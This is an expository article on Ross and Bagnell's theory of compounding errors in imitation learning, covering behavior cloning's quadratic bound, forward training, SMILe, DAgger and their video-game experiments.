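# Ross and Bagnell on compounding errors in imitation learning

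## Why copying an expert differs from ordinary supervised learning

In imitation learning, a program learns a task from examples of an expert performing it. The expert is often a person, sometimes another program. Engineers use imitation learning for tasks that people can demonstrate but find hard to write down as rules, such as driving or choosing where a walking robot should step. The simplest version, behavior cloning, treats the task as ordinary prediction. An engineer records what the expert saw and did at each moment, then trains a program (the learner) to predict the expert's action from what the expert saw. The learner has no further contact with the expert. Large-scale robot control today relies mainly on this method and its relatives, as Park and Levine note in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026).

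Stéphane Ross and J. Andrew Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that treating imitation as ordinary prediction can fail, and worked out how badly. Both were at Carnegie Mellon University, Ross as a doctoral student, and they presented the paper in May 2010 at AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics, in Sardinia.

### A car that leaves the road

Five years later, *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) gave the clearest account of the failure, using a racing game as its example. A person drives a car around the course while the computer records each screen image and the steering angle the person chose for it. Linear regression then fits a steering rule to these pairs, predicting the angle as a weighted sum of numbers taken from the image. This is textbook supervised learning, which fits a rule that maps inputs to correct outputs. When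 the rule controls the steering, the car soon goes off the road. Over many laps, it fails about three or four times per lap.

Bagnell goes through the explanations that a machine learning practitioner would try first when the cloned driver keeps falling off the track. The model is not too simple, since a linear rule, which is just a weighted sum, predicts the person's steering well. The rule has not overfitted by absorbing accidents of its training images either, because its error on driving held back from training is close to its training error. More data does not help, and the cloned driver still falls off several times a lap however many images the person supplies. The quantity of data is very unlikely to have been the cause, because a later training method, in which the person labels images from the learner's own driving, brought the failures close to zero with the same number of labeled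 examples.

The effect of overfitting looks less straightforward than it did in 2015. In simulated robot-arm tasks, Park and Levine found that a cloned policy's success often kept rising long after its error on held-out demonstrations had begun to climb. They suggest, but did not test quantitatively, that a policy that has partly memorized its demonstrations stays close to the nearest one and so avoids unfamiliar situations. If they are right, this supports Bagnell's diagnosis. Either way, held-out error on the expert's driving is a poor guide to how well the learner will drive.

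The learner goes wrong in the game because its actions change its later inputs. Bagnell simplifies the choice to "steer left" or "steer right". With some small probability, the learner picks the side the person would not have picked, and the car moves off the center of the road. The next screen image is unlike most of the training images, because the person rarely let the car get there. Training kept the rule's average error low, but most of the training views were from the middle of the road, so views from nearer the edge had almost no effect on that average. A second wrong choice is therefore more likely than the first, and it takes the car even closer to the edge, where training images are rarer still.

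A program that reads handwritten digits on envelopes also makes mistakes, but misreading a 7 on one envelope doesn't affect the handwriting on the next.

### The terms, with the car as example

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, a follow-up to the first paper, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) set out the terms in a compact form that later work has largely kept.

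A *state* is the situation in which the learner has to decide, here one screen image. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. The fitted steering rule is a policy, written π, and so is the human driver's way of steering, written π*. The *horizon* T is the number of decisions in one run of the task. If a run is one lap of a hundred seconds, with ten steering decisions a second, T is 1,000. Bagnell adds that T is better understood as an effective horizon, the length of time over which one mistake can keep doing harm. If the game put the car back on the center line every ten seconds, a mistake could affect at most a hundred decisions, however long the race.

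The *state distribution* of a policy, written d(π), is how often each state occurs when that policy is in control, averaged over the T steps. The human driver's distribution, d(π*), consists almost entirely of views from the middle of the road, while the clone's, d(π), includes more views from the verge. The difference between the two is called *distribution shift*, or covariate shift.

The theory mostly uses the *0-1 loss* to score a single decision. This loss is 0 if the learner chooses the expert's action and 1 otherwise. (For a continuous steering angle, a squared difference is more natural, and the follow-up paper allows for that.) Averaging the 0-1 loss over states gives the *error rate* ε, the probability that learner and expert disagree. The error rate depends on whose states are averaged. A clone might disagree with the driver on 1 percent of the states the driver meets and on 20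 percent of the states it meets itself. Behavior cloning minimizes the first rate because only the driver's states are recorded.

Disagreement matters because of what it leads to, and for this the theory uses a cost. Each action in each state carries an expected cost between 0 and 1. In the game this could be 1 for every step the car spends off the road and 0 otherwise. The *total cost* J(π) is the expected sum of these costs over the T steps when π drives:

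J(π) = T × (average cost per step, over states drawn from d(π)).

With the off-road cost, J(π) is the expected number of steps per lap that the car spends on the grass. The learner may never observe this cost. It observes only what the expert did, so the goal of the theory is to guarantee, for any cost, that if π imitates π* well enough, J(π) exceeds J(π*) by at most a stated amount. If the cost is the 0-1 loss, J(π) is the expected number of times the learner disagrees with the expert over the run.

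The difficulty is that behavior cloning controls ε on the states the expert visits, while J(π) is an average over the states the learner visits.

The word "reductions" in the 2010 title refers to a general way of getting such guarantees. A *reduction* solves a hard learning problem by turning it into easier ones, handing those to an existing solver, and converting the answers back. *Learning Reductions that Really Work* (Beygelzimer, Daumé and colleagues, 2015) gives a standard example, which sorts inputs into k classes by training k yes-or-no predictors, one for each class. If these have an average error rate of ε, the combined classifier has an error rate of at most (k − 1)ε. With ten possible steering directions and an average error of 1 percent on the yes-or-no questions, the steering choice is wrong at most 9 percent of the time on the same images. The guarantee bounds the error on the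 hard problem by a multiple of the error on the easier ones, so it is worthless when the easier problems are so noisy that no predictor can get ε low.

Behavior cloning is also a reduction, from driving to classification, and any classification or regression method can serve as its solver. The open question is how an error of ε on the expert's states translates into total cost on the states the learner visits.

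### How acting breaks the i.i.d. assumption

Ordinary supervised learning assumes that examples are *independent and identically distributed*, or i.i.d. "Identically distributed" means that every example, in training and in later use, comes from the same distribution. "Independent" means that no example influences another. The envelopes roughly satisfy both conditions. Under this assumption, an error rate measured on held-out examples carries over to use, so a policy with error rate ε would make Tε mistakes on average in T decisions. For the lap of 1,000 decisions, an error rate of 1 percent would mean ten steering mistakes, most of which a decent driver could correct.

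Ordinary supervised learning assumes that examples are independent and that training and test examples come from the same distribution. A learned policy that steers a car violates both assumptions. Each image depends on the steering at the previous step, so the images are not independent. The training images come from d(π*), the distribution when the person drives, but in use the images come from d(π), the distribution when the policy drives.

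Errors compound mainly because the learner's states are distributed differently from the expert's, rather than because successive states are dependent. Expected values add whether or not events are independent, so if the car kept seeing images distributed as in the person's driving, it would still make Tε mistakes on average over T frames, however closely each frame resembled the next. Dependence could bunch the mistakes together without changing their expected number. That number rises above Tε only when the learner reaches states on which it errs more often than on the expert's.

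We cannot train on the right distribution from the start, because d(π) depends on the policy that training has yet to produce. Changing the steering rule changes both how well it handles a given image and which images come up. Ross and colleagues point out that with unknown and complex dynamics, the only way to learn d(π) is to run π and watch. They add that this double dependence makes the combined problem non-convex, even when the loss for each state is convex in the policy and an optimizer could therefore find the best policy for any fixed set of states.

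Bagnell also has two objections to the suggestion of gathering demonstrations for every road condition so that no view is unfamiliar. First, there are far more possible images than anyone could collect by driving. Second, even with all of them, there may be no rule of the chosen kind (in the linear case, no set of weights) that handles every image well. The assumption that a perfect rule exists within the chosen family is called *realizability*, and Bagnell considers it far too strict for practice. Machine learning practitioners normally accept a rule that does well on average over the inputs that actually occur, but for a driving policy, those inputs depend on the policy itself.

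The diagnosis is still standard. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, lists the same limitation for every variant of behavior cloning, including the newest generative ones: demonstrations cover only the states the expert reached, and a slightly misaligned grasp can put the robot in a state the expert never encountered.

### ALVINN and the missing mistakes

The problem is nearly as old as learned driving. In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau, also at Carnegie Mellon, built ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van using a coarse camera image and a laser range finder. Pomerleau (1989) reports that the network drove the van along a 400-meter path through a wooded part of the campus at half a meter per second.

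That network learned from artificial images of roads, not from a human driver. Photographing enough real roads in enough conditions was impractical, so Pomerleau wrote a program to draw the images and trained the network on 1,200 of them. The program randomly varied nearly 200 settings, including the van's position relative to the center of the road, and the correct answer for each picture was the curve that would bring the van back to the center. The training set therefore included off-center views paired with the correct steering. Pomerleau was already planning to train the network on a person's live driving, and warned that it would then need examples of how to return to the center after a mistake, as well as examples of accurate driving.

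The artificial roads took about six hours of computing to draw, and a network trained on gentle bends did badly on a sharp one. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau describes the switch to live driving and the remedy that went with it. For each camera image, the software made 14 more, seven shifted to the left and seven to the right in quarter-meter steps, so that the van appeared off-center. It then adjusted the person's steering direction to match each shift. After about five minutes of training on a person's driving, the network could steer the van at its top speed of 20 miles per hour.

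Pomerleau also had to deal with training examples that were not independent. On a long straight stretch, the network received so many similar images in a row that it could lose its ability to steer through bends. Pomerleau fixed this by keeping a varied store of 200 recent scenes and replacing only 15 at a time.

These fixes worked, and Bagnell still recommends the papers, but the fixes depend on knowing the task well. Pomerleau knew in advance which mistake mattered (drifting sideways) and could compute both what the camera would then see and the right correction. All three steps are much harder for a robot hand that has knocked over a cup or a game character that has jumped too early. Pomerleau's work on the van also did not establish how much worse a cloned policy could perform than its error rate would suggest.

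Ross and Bagnell proved that the performance gap between a cloned policy and the expert can grow with the square of the horizon, rather than linearly as the i.i.d. assumption would suggest. They also proposed two training methods, forward training and SMILe, that need no model of the likely mistakes. Both methods gradually shift control from the expert to the learner over several rounds of training, and the expert supplies the correct actions for states that the learner's errors have helped to reach. This approach is now called interactive imitation learning, and Ross and Bagnell proved stronger guarantees for both methods than for behavior cloning.

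## The quadratic bound on behavior cloning

The first theorem in Ross and Bagnell's paper turns an error rate on the expert's states into a ceiling on total cost when the learner is in control. Suppose the learner's action differs from the expert's with probability ε, averaged over the T steps of runs in which the expert acts. Then, as Ross and colleagues restate the result,

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

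If the cost is the 0-1 loss, the expert's cost is zero, so the learner makes at most T²ε mistakes on average in the states it reaches itself.

For the lap of 1,000 steering decisions with an error rate of 1 percent, T²ε is 10,000, whereas the i.i.d. assumption gave Tε, or 10. Since a lap has only 1,000 steps, the theorem guarantees nothing at that error rate. It becomes informative only when ε falls below 1/T, here one error in 1,000 decisions. To guarantee at most 10 extra steps off the road, the engineer would need a rule that errs no more than once in 100,000 decisions when tested on the person's driving.

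### The premises

Ross and Bagnell assume that the expert is deterministic, so it always takes the same action in a given state. In a concurrent 2010 analysis, *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, Syed and Schapire name this assumption as a difference from their own work. Each step costs between 0 and 1, so a run of T steps costs at most T.

The theorem takes the error rate ε as given, so it applies to any trained policy, regardless of the training algorithm or the number of expert demonstrations. It also holds if ε is only an upper bound on the error rate. This is useful in practice because many training methods minimize a smooth upper bound on the 0-1 loss.

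The theorem does not assume that the learner can recover from mistakes. It may be impossible to bring the car back to the road, and the learner may act absurdly in states the expert never visits. Since ε measures error only in states the expert does visit, the proof must assume the worst about the others. The theorem also does not assume that the expert is good, because it only compares the learner with the expert.

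### The proof

Suppose two identical cars start at the same point, one driven by the person and one by the learner. Random events affect both cars in the same way, so if both are in the same state and take the same action, the same thing happens to both. They stay in the same state until the learner first picks a different action.

Let ε₁ be the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert at step 1, ε₂ the probability at step 2, and so on, each measured over the states the expert visits at that step. These T probabilities average ε, so they sum to Tε.

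1. Until its first mistake, the learner meets exactly the expert's states. It can therefore have made a mistake by step t only if it disagrees with the expert on at least one of the first t states of the expert's run.
2. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. This is the *union bound*, and it holds whether or not the events are independent. The probability of a mistake by step t is therefore at most ε₁ + … + εₜ.
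3. If the learner has made no mistake so far, it pays what the expert pays at step t. Otherwise it pays at most 1 and the expert pays at least 0. The expected extra cost at step t is thus no more than the probability of a mistake by then.
4. Adding up the steps counts ε₁ in all T of them, ε₂ in T − 1 of them, and the last error probability once:

J(π) − J(π*) ≤ Tε₁ + (T − 1)ε₂ + … + 1·ε_T ≤ T(ε₁ + … + ε_T) = T²ε.

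The last inequality is loose because it bounds the effect of every error as if the error had happened at the first step, where it could affect the whole run.

Janson (2024), in *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning*, proves the same bound with a shorter argument. Janson considers runs in which the expert acts for some number of steps and the learner acts for the rest. Moving the switch one step later changes who chooses one action, in a state that the expert reached. This has no effect if the two agree there, and changes the total cost by at most T if they disagree, because the total cost of a run is at most T. The expected number of disagreements on the expert's states over a run is Tε, so moving the switch step by step from an all-learner run to an all-expert run changes the expected cost by at most T × Tε = T²ε.

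One factor of T therefore counts the decisions that can go wrong, and the other is the most that one wrong decision can add to the total cost if the learner continues alone. Forward training improves on the second factor when the recoverability constant u is small. This constant bounds the cost that a mistake adds if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

### A worked example

Suppose T = 100, ε = 0.001, and any mistake puts the car in a ditch for the rest of the run, with a cost of 1 for that step and every later one. The expert never goes into the ditch, so its total cost is 0.

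Suppose first that the errors are evenly spread, with an independent chance of 0.001 at each step. The chance that the car is in the ditch at step t is 1 − 0.999ᵗ, which rises from 0.1 percent at the first step to about 9.5 percent at the last. Adding up the hundred probabilities gives an expected cost of about 4.9. If T doubles to 200, the cost is about 18.8, nearly four times as much. (The union bound would give 5.05 for T = 100. It is slightly too high because it counts a run twice if the learner disagrees with the expert at two of its steps.)

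If all the error is in the first decision, the learner gets that decision wrong with probability 0.1 and makes no errors on the expert's later states. The average error rate over 100 steps is still 0.001, but one run in ten spends all 100 steps in the ditch, so the expected cost is 10, which is exactly T²ε.

If errors had no after-effects, as with the handwritten envelopes, the expected cost would be 0.1.

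| Errors on the expert's states, ε = 0.001 | Expected cost, T = 100 | Expected cost, T = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| No after-effects, each error costs 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Evenly spread, each error permanent | 4.9 | 18.8 |
| All in the first decision, permanent | 10 | 40 |

All three learners would get the same score on held-out demonstrations, although for T = 100 one of them incurs a hundred times the cost of another.

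### Problems that reach the bound

A bound is *tight* if some problem attains it, at least up to a constant factor. Ross and Bagnell gave an imitation problem in which the cloned policy's cost is

J(π) = (1 − εT)J(π*) + T²ε.

This is an average over two kinds of run. With probability 1 − εT the learner has the same cost as the expert, and with probability εT it incurs the maximum cost of 1 at all T steps. If the expert's cost is zero, the extra cost is T²ε, as in the last row of the table. If the expert's cost were 20 over 100 steps, the learner in the example would have an expected cost of 0.9 × 20 + 10 = 28. The extra cost is then 8 rather than 10, because a maximum-cost run adds only 80 to the expert's cost instead of 100.

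Janson gives a similar example with three states. From the starting state, the expert always moves to a good state and stays there, collecting a reward of 1 per step. The learner chooses wrongly at the start with probability Tε and lands in a bad state, where it collects nothing for the rest of the run. It also picks the wrong action in the bad state, but the expert never goes there, so these later errors do not count toward ε. The starting state gives no reward, so the loss is εT(T − 1), or 9.9 with the numbers above.

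Kääriäinen had found quadratic growth in 2006, in sequence prediction, where a program predicts each item of a sequence with the help of the previous one. In training, the program receives the correct previous item. In use, it has only its own last prediction. Ross and colleagues give Kääriäinen's formula for the expected number of mistakes over T items:

T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)] / (4ε) + 1/2.

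For T = 100 and ε = 0.001 this comes to about 4.7, and for T = 200 to about 17.7.

*Imitation Learning* (Vodrahalli, 2017) illustrates the mechanism with a game. In each round, the player sees a picture of a 0 or a 1 and presses a button labeled 0 or 1. In the first round, the correct button is the pictured digit. After that, it is the pictured digit if the previous correct answer was 0, and the other digit if it was 1. A player who knows this rule but slips once will apply it to a wrong previous answer, and so press the wrong button in every round until a second slip cancels the first. The expert never slips, so the demonstrations contain no examples of recovering from a mistake.

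Suppose the learner in this game slips with probability ε in each round, independently of the other rounds. Its answer in round t is wrong exactly when the number of slips so far is odd, which has probability [1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵗ]/2. Summing over T rounds gives Kääriäinen's formula. The total is a little below the 4.9 in the ditch example because a second slip cancels the first. When Tε is small, both totals are about T²ε/2. Over a very long game, the proportion of wrong answers levels off at one half, so the total cannot keep growing quadratically at a fixed ε.

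These examples show that improving the T² in the theorem requires an additional assumption, but not that every way of learning from an expert must incur T². *Lower Bounds for Learning Reductions* defines the broader kind of result, which must show that for every reduction there is a learning problem on which a given shortfall on the easier task leads to at least a stated shortfall on the harder one. Ross and Bagnell's example covers only one reduction, behavior cloning.

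Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, add that in Ross and Bagnell's example a learner needs to watch only one run to match the expert perfectly. In Janson's version, for instance, the expert passes through just two states, and a single run contains the right action for both, so a learner that still errs one time in ten at the start has ignored its demonstration. The example assumes this error rate without explaining why a sensible learner would have it. Researchers later took up the separate question of how much cost is unavoidable with a limited number of demonstrations.

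### Experts who randomize

Syed and Schapire allow the expert to act differently in the same state, as a human driver might steer differently at the same spot. They assume that the learner is deterministic and that at every step, on the expert's states, its action differs from the expert's with probability at most ε, which is stricter than an average of ε over the run. They count reward instead of cost, with a maximum of R per step, and prove that the learner's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most 2√ε·T²·R.

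For small ε this is a much weaker guarantee. With T = 100, ε = 0.001 and R = 1, it allows a shortfall of 632 in a task where the maximum total reward is 100.

Syed and Schapire get the square root by splitting the disagreement into two parts. For any threshold δ, the expert takes the learner's action with probability at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε/δ of the expert's states. They bound the loss from the remaining randomness on those states by δT²R, and the loss from the other states, where the expert may usually take a different action, by (ε/δ)T²R. The sum of the two bounds is smallest when δ = √ε.

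The split is unnecessary. By the union bound, the probability that the expert departs from the learner's choices anywhere in a run is at most Tε. Every run without a departure is at least as likely under the learner, since the learner takes those actions with certainty. The learner therefore keeps the reward from all of these runs and loses at most TR on each of the others, so its expected shortfall is at most T²εR. Syed and Schapire use this argument inside one of their lemmas, and applying it directly to the error rate gives the same T²ε bound for an expert who randomizes.

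This also affects their second theorem, which limits the shortfall to 4εT³R plus the expert's own shortfall relative to the best possible policy. Because this bound varies with ε rather than √ε, Syed and Schapire conclude that near-optimal experts are easier to imitate and require fewer demonstrations. But the direct argument gives a bound proportional to ε for any expert, so the contrast between their two theorems only weakly supports that conclusion.

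Suppose an optimal expert tosses a coin in every state to choose between two equally good actions. A deterministic learner that always picks one of the two performs as well as the expert but disagrees with it half the time, so ε = 0.5 and all of these bounds are useless.

### Why the bound does not predict typical cost

Bagnell writes that making on the order of T²ε mistakes, written O(T²ε), is "the best we can hope for". That is correct for a guarantee that must cover every possible task, but the learner may do far better on a particular task. The cost reaches the full T²ε only if the errors come at the very start, are never repaired, and lead to the maximum cost at every later step. Spreading the errors evenly halves the cost. If the learner returned to the expert's states within five steps of any mistake, each mistake would add at most 5 to the total cost. The expected cost in the worked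 example would then be at most about 0.5, and this limit would double if T doubled.

Resets have a similar effect. For the lap of 1,000 decisions with an error rate of 0.0001, T²ε is 100. If the game puts the car back every 100 decisions to where the person would be, the theorem applies to each stretch separately. Each stretch adds at most 100² × 0.0001 = 1, so the ten stretches in the lap add at most 10.

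Quadratic growth also depends on ε staying the same as the task gets longer. In the last row of the table, keeping ε fixed meant raising the chance of a wrong first decision from 0.1 to 0.2. Suppose the chance stays at 0.1 instead, as it might if the first decision is equally hard regardless of the run's length. The expected cost is then 10 for T = 100 and 20 for T = 200. It still equals T²ε in both cases, but it only doubles because ε, the average error rate, falls from 0.001 to 0.0005. The theorem doesn't specify how ε changes with task length, so an engineer who wants to predict the cost of a longer run has to find that out separately.

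The racing clone failed three or four times per lap, which is consistent with compounding errors, but laps of one length cannot show whether cost grows with the square of T. Many researchers still came to treat quadratic growth as a property of behavior cloning itself. Foster, Block and Misra write in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the method "is thought to" need a number of demonstrations that grows with the square of the horizon, and that this belief motivated various online algorithms with linear growth under stronger assumptions.

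## Forward training and SMILe

Ross and Bagnell's two methods collect the examples of recovery that ordinary demonstrations lack.

### Forward training

Forward training builds a separate policy for each of the T steps, starting with the first. Bagnell describes the loop for a car:

1. The person drives. The engineer records the first image of each run with the person's steering choice, and fits a policy π₁ to these pairs by ordinary supervised learning.
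2. In a new set of runs, π₁ makes the first decision and then the person takes the wheel. The engineer fits π₂ to the person's choices at step 2.
3. In round k, the policies already trained make the first k − 1 decisions, the person takes over, and the engineer fits πₖ to the person's choices at step k.
4. After T rounds the person has no steps left, and the T policies drive the whole run in sequence.

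If π₁ tends to drift left, the runs in round 2 reach step 2 with the car a little left of center, and π₂ learns the person's correction. Each policy trains on the distribution of states it will encounter in use. The method also avoids the circularity that makes d(π) awkward to train on, because the states at step k depend only on decisions before step k, and the policies that make those decisions are already fixed by round k.

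The guarantee comes from replacing the expert with the learner one step at a time. Let J₍ₜ₎ be the total cost when the learner makes the first t decisions and the expert makes the rest, so that J₍₀₎ = J(π*) and J₍T₎ = J(π). Moving from J₍ₜ₋₁₎ to J₍ₜ₎ changes only who decides at step t, in a state that the learner's own earlier decisions led to. If the two agree there, the cost stays the same. If they disagree, the learner's action adds at most u, because the expert takes over at the next step. Write εₜ for the probability that they disagree at step t, on the learner's own states. Each move then adds at most uεₜ, and the T moves together give

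J(π) ≤ J(π*) + u(ε₁ + … + ε_T) = J(π*) + uTε.

Janson's proof of the T²ε bound makes the same switch in the opposite order, so the learner's disagreements with the expert occur on the expert's states, and each can add up to T to the total cost.

Ross and colleagues prove the uTε bound for any policy with error rate ε on the states it visits, regardless of the training method. Forward training is one way to get such a policy, since ε is the average error of its T classifiers, provided each has enough data for its training error to carry over to new runs.

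### When u is small

The recoverability constant has an exact definition. Let Qₖ(s, a) be the expected cost over k steps of taking action a in state s and letting the expert act from then on. Then u is a number such that

Q_(T−t+1)(s, a) − Q_(T−t+1)(s, π*) ≤ u

for every action a, every step t, and every state s that the learner can reach at that step.

If the cost is the 0-1 loss, u is at most 1, because the expert never disagrees with itself after taking over. The bound then adds nothing, since the expected number of disagreements on the learner's own states is Tε by definition. It is useful for other costs, such as time spent off the road. If the person can always bring the car back to where it would have been within five steps, u is at most 5, and the bound on the extra cost is 5Tε instead of T²ε.

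Recovery may also be gradual. Ross and colleagues note that u stays bounded for any horizon if the effect of a changed state fades exponentially while the expert is in control. If a mistake adds at most 1 to the cost at first, and this effect shrinks by a fifth at each step, the total added cost is at most 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5.

But in the ditch example, even an expert cannot get the car out. A mistake at the first step costs 100, so u = T and forward training's bound is again T²ε, no better than the guarantee for behavior cloning.

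Since u covers the worst action in the worst reachable state, a single dangerous bend can determine its value for the whole track. If most mistakes put the car on the grass for two steps but one bend has a ditch, u is still close to T. The step-by-step argument allows a finer estimate that weights each disagreement by the harm it actually does, but an engineer would need to know how much harm each one does to use it.

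### The price of one policy per step

For a lap of 1,000 decisions, forward training needs 1,000 rounds, and the engineer cannot stop early because the later steps would have no policy. It also collects data slowly. A lap of behavior cloning yields 1,000 labeled images for a single policy, but a run of forward training yields only one label for that round's policy. If each policy needed 1,000 labels, the car would have to make a million runs, averaging half a lap each. Ross and colleagues conclude that the method is unusable for most real applications, where T is large or has no fixed value. Bagnell recommends it only for short, fixed horizons with plentiful data.

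### SMILe

SMILe, short for Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning, trains policies that apply at any time step and combines them at random. It starts with a policy π₀ that always asks the expert and does what the expert says. In round n:

1. The current mixture πₙ₋₁ drives, and the expert labels the states it reaches.
2. A supervised learner fits a new policy π̂ₙ to the labels from this round.
3. The new policy joins the mixture with probability α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, which comes entirely out of the expert's share:

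πₙ = πₙ₋₁ + α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹(π̂ₙ − π₀).

At every step of a run, SMILe selects the policy that acts at random, using these probabilities. The expert's probability after n rounds is (1 − α)ⁿ. The engineer can stop after any number of rounds N, then remove the expert and scale up the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

With α = 0.1, the value Ross and Bagnell used, the expert's share falls to 90 percent after the first round, 81 percent after the second, and 12 percent after 20. When the expert is then removed, the first policy makes 11 percent of the decisions and the last makes 1.5 percent. Oddly, the largest share goes to the first policy, which is an ordinary behavior clone because it trained only on states from the expert's own driving. The first five policies together make almost half of the decisions.

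The theory calls for much slower mixing. Attia and Dayan (2018), in *Global overview of Imitation Learning*, reproduce two lemmas from the 2010 paper that explain why. One bounds the effect of removing the expert. After (2/α) ln T rounds, the expert's share is at most 1/T², so the chance that a run of T steps consults the expert is at most 1/T. A run costs at most T, so removing the expert adds at most 1 to the expected total cost. For α = 0.1 and a lap of 1,000 decisions, reaching this bound takes 139 rounds.

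The other lemma limits α. When a new policy acts only once in a run, its training error is a fair guide to its effect, because the previous mixture produced the state in which it acts. If it acts repeatedly, its later actions may come in states that its earlier ones led to. The lemma accounts for one or two actions by the new policy and uses the worst case for three or more, so α must be small enough to make three or more very rare. This requires α of order 1/T² and a number of rounds of order T² log T. For T = 100, setting α to exactly 1/T² gives α = 0.0001 and about 92,000 rounds.

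In return, SMILe's cost grows almost linearly with the horizon T for some classes of problem. Ross, Bagnell and Gordon's talk slides, *Reduction of Imitation Learning to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound as order T log(T)ε + 1. Here ε is the average, over rounds, of each new policy's error on the states reached by the previous mixture, so early in training it mostly reflects states reached under the expert's control. Running 92,000 rounds with a human expert is impractical, and 20 rounds at α = 0.1 are far outside the conditions of the proof.

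### Where the mixing came from

Ross and Bagnell adapted gradual mixing from conservative policy iteration, which Kakade and Langford (2002) introduced in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* for programs that learn from rewards instead of from an expert. The algorithm moves a small amount of probability toward a policy that appears better instead of switching to it entirely, because a large change could take the program to states where its estimates are wrong. Vieillard, Pietquin and Geist (2019) note in *Deep Conservative Policy Iteration* that researchers had rarely implemented this influential algorithm, and only on toy problems.

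SMILe most closely resembles SEARN, which Daumé, Langford and Marcu designed for problems such as labeling the words of a sentence, where each output depends on others (*Search-based Structured Prediction*, 2009). SEARN also starts from an optimal policy and mixes in learned ones. For each state, SMILe needs only the expert's choice of action, whereas SEARN needs the eventual loss from every possible action, which means trying each one and letting the current policy finish the run.

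SEARN also divides control differently from SMILe. Each new policy in SEARN takes probability from the whole mixture, including earlier learned policies, so the newest policy has the largest share and the first has the smallest. In SMILe this order is reversed. SEARN's proof assumes the worst possible outcome once a new policy acts twice in a run, so α must be of order 1/T³. For T = 100, SEARN therefore needs about 9.2 million rounds, a hundred times as many as SMILe.

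### DAgger

Ross and colleagues criticized SMILe because some policies in the mixture are worse than others and because switching randomly between them can make the controller unstable. In a follow-up paper at AISTATS in 2011, they proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which produces a single deterministic policy.

In the first round the expert drives, and the learner trains on the recording as in behavior cloning. In each later round the current policy drives while the expert gives the action it would have taken in every state. The software records these actions without executing them, adds them to the data from all earlier rounds, and trains a new policy on all of it. At the end the engineer keeps the policy that does best on validation runs. The expert can also make some of the decisions in early rounds, when a poor policy might otherwise spend its time in states that later policies will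 never reach.

Forward training and SMILe can use any classifier with a low error rate, but DAgger's guarantee requires a *no-regret* learning algorithm. Such an algorithm learns over a sequence of rounds, and in each round it must commit to a policy before it sees the data on which it will be scored. Its regret is its average error over the rounds minus the average error of the best single policy chosen with hindsight. A no-regret algorithm reduces this difference toward zero as the rounds continue.

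In DAgger, the data for each round come from the policy chosen for that round, so its score is its error rate on its own states. Let ε_N be the average error of the best single policy in hindsight over the states of all N rounds. If regret is close to zero, the policies' average error on their own states is close to ε_N, and at least one of them must do as well as the average. Putting that policy into the uTε bound gives

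J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1),

where O(1) is an amount that does not grow with T. The number of rounds required is of order uT, apart from logarithmic factors, if each round includes unlimited runs.

Without the extra assumption, a learner could fit its past data perfectly in every round and still fail, because each new policy might run into new problems. Pooling the data helps prevent this. After 20 rounds of equal size, one more round makes up less than 5 percent of the data, so a stable learning algorithm changes its policy only slightly. The proof covers this approach when the training loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped with a single lowest point), and it also covers other no-regret methods. Bagnell wrote in 2015 that formal results existed only for settings such as linear predictors and kernel machines, but that DAgger often worked well outside them.

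### The game experiments

Ross and Bagnell tested their approach on two video games in 2010 and reported that it performed better than behavior cloning. The expert was a person for Super Tux Kart, the racing game in Bagnell's example, and a near-optimal planning program for Super Mario Bros. The 2011 paper used both games again to compare SMILe with DAgger.

In the 2011 racing test, the track floated in space and the game put the kart back in the center whenever it fell off. The learner was a linear rule that set the steering five times a second from an image of 25 by 19 pixels. Each method received one lap of training data per round, about 1,000 labeled images, for 20 rounds. Extra laps by the human expert did not help behavior cloning, because they were nearly all alike. SMILe improved on behavior cloning, but its kart still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, the kart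 almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

Ross and colleagues attribute SMILe's remaining falls partly to its random choices. This is plausible because, in a lap of 1,000 decisions, the first round's behavior clone has a large enough share of the mixture that it would be in control for more than a hundred of them.

The Mario learner decided five times a second which of four buttons to press, using about 27,000 yes-or-no features of recent screen images. Its score was the average distance Mario covered on randomly generated stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. Under behavior cloning, Mario often got stuck against obstacles because the planner always jumped well before reaching one, so its demonstrations never showed Mario right next to one. SMILe, SEARN and DAgger all did much better because their training runs included these situations and the planner's actions for getting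 out of them.

DAgger outperformed SMILe, and it outperformed SEARN at all ten mixing rates tried. It averaged 2,980 units when the planner made no decisions after the first round, and 3,030 when the planner's share of decisions halved each round. Ross and colleagues suggest that occasional help from the planner got Mario unstuck and produced more varied data, though the difference is small.

They also tested the methods on handwritten words, where a program reads letters from left to right and uses its previous guess to help identify the next letter. The gap was narrower here, with 83.6 percent accuracy when the previous letter was always correct in training and 85.5 percent for DAgger. SEARN did about as well as DAgger even when it switched completely to the new policy in each round, which had made it unstable in the Mario game. Errors compound less in this task because a wrong guess changes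 only a small part of the next input, while the image of the next letter stays the same.

### Labels on request

All of these methods need an expert who is available during training, whereas behavior cloning can use existing recordings. In SMILe and DAgger, the expert must choose actions for situations the learner has got into. This is easy for the Mario planner, which can calculate an answer for any state. It is harder for a person, who has to turn a steering wheel while the learner controls the car. Forward training is more natural for a person, because they drive the car themselves from the handover onward.

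In a master's thesis, Hanczor (2018) argues that the labeling burden of DAgger and similar methods may limit who can act as the expert and which problems the methods suit. Many early labels are also wasted, since a barely trained policy reaches states that the final policy will not. Hanczor addressed these problems by updating the policy more often and using its uncertainty to choose which states the expert should label.

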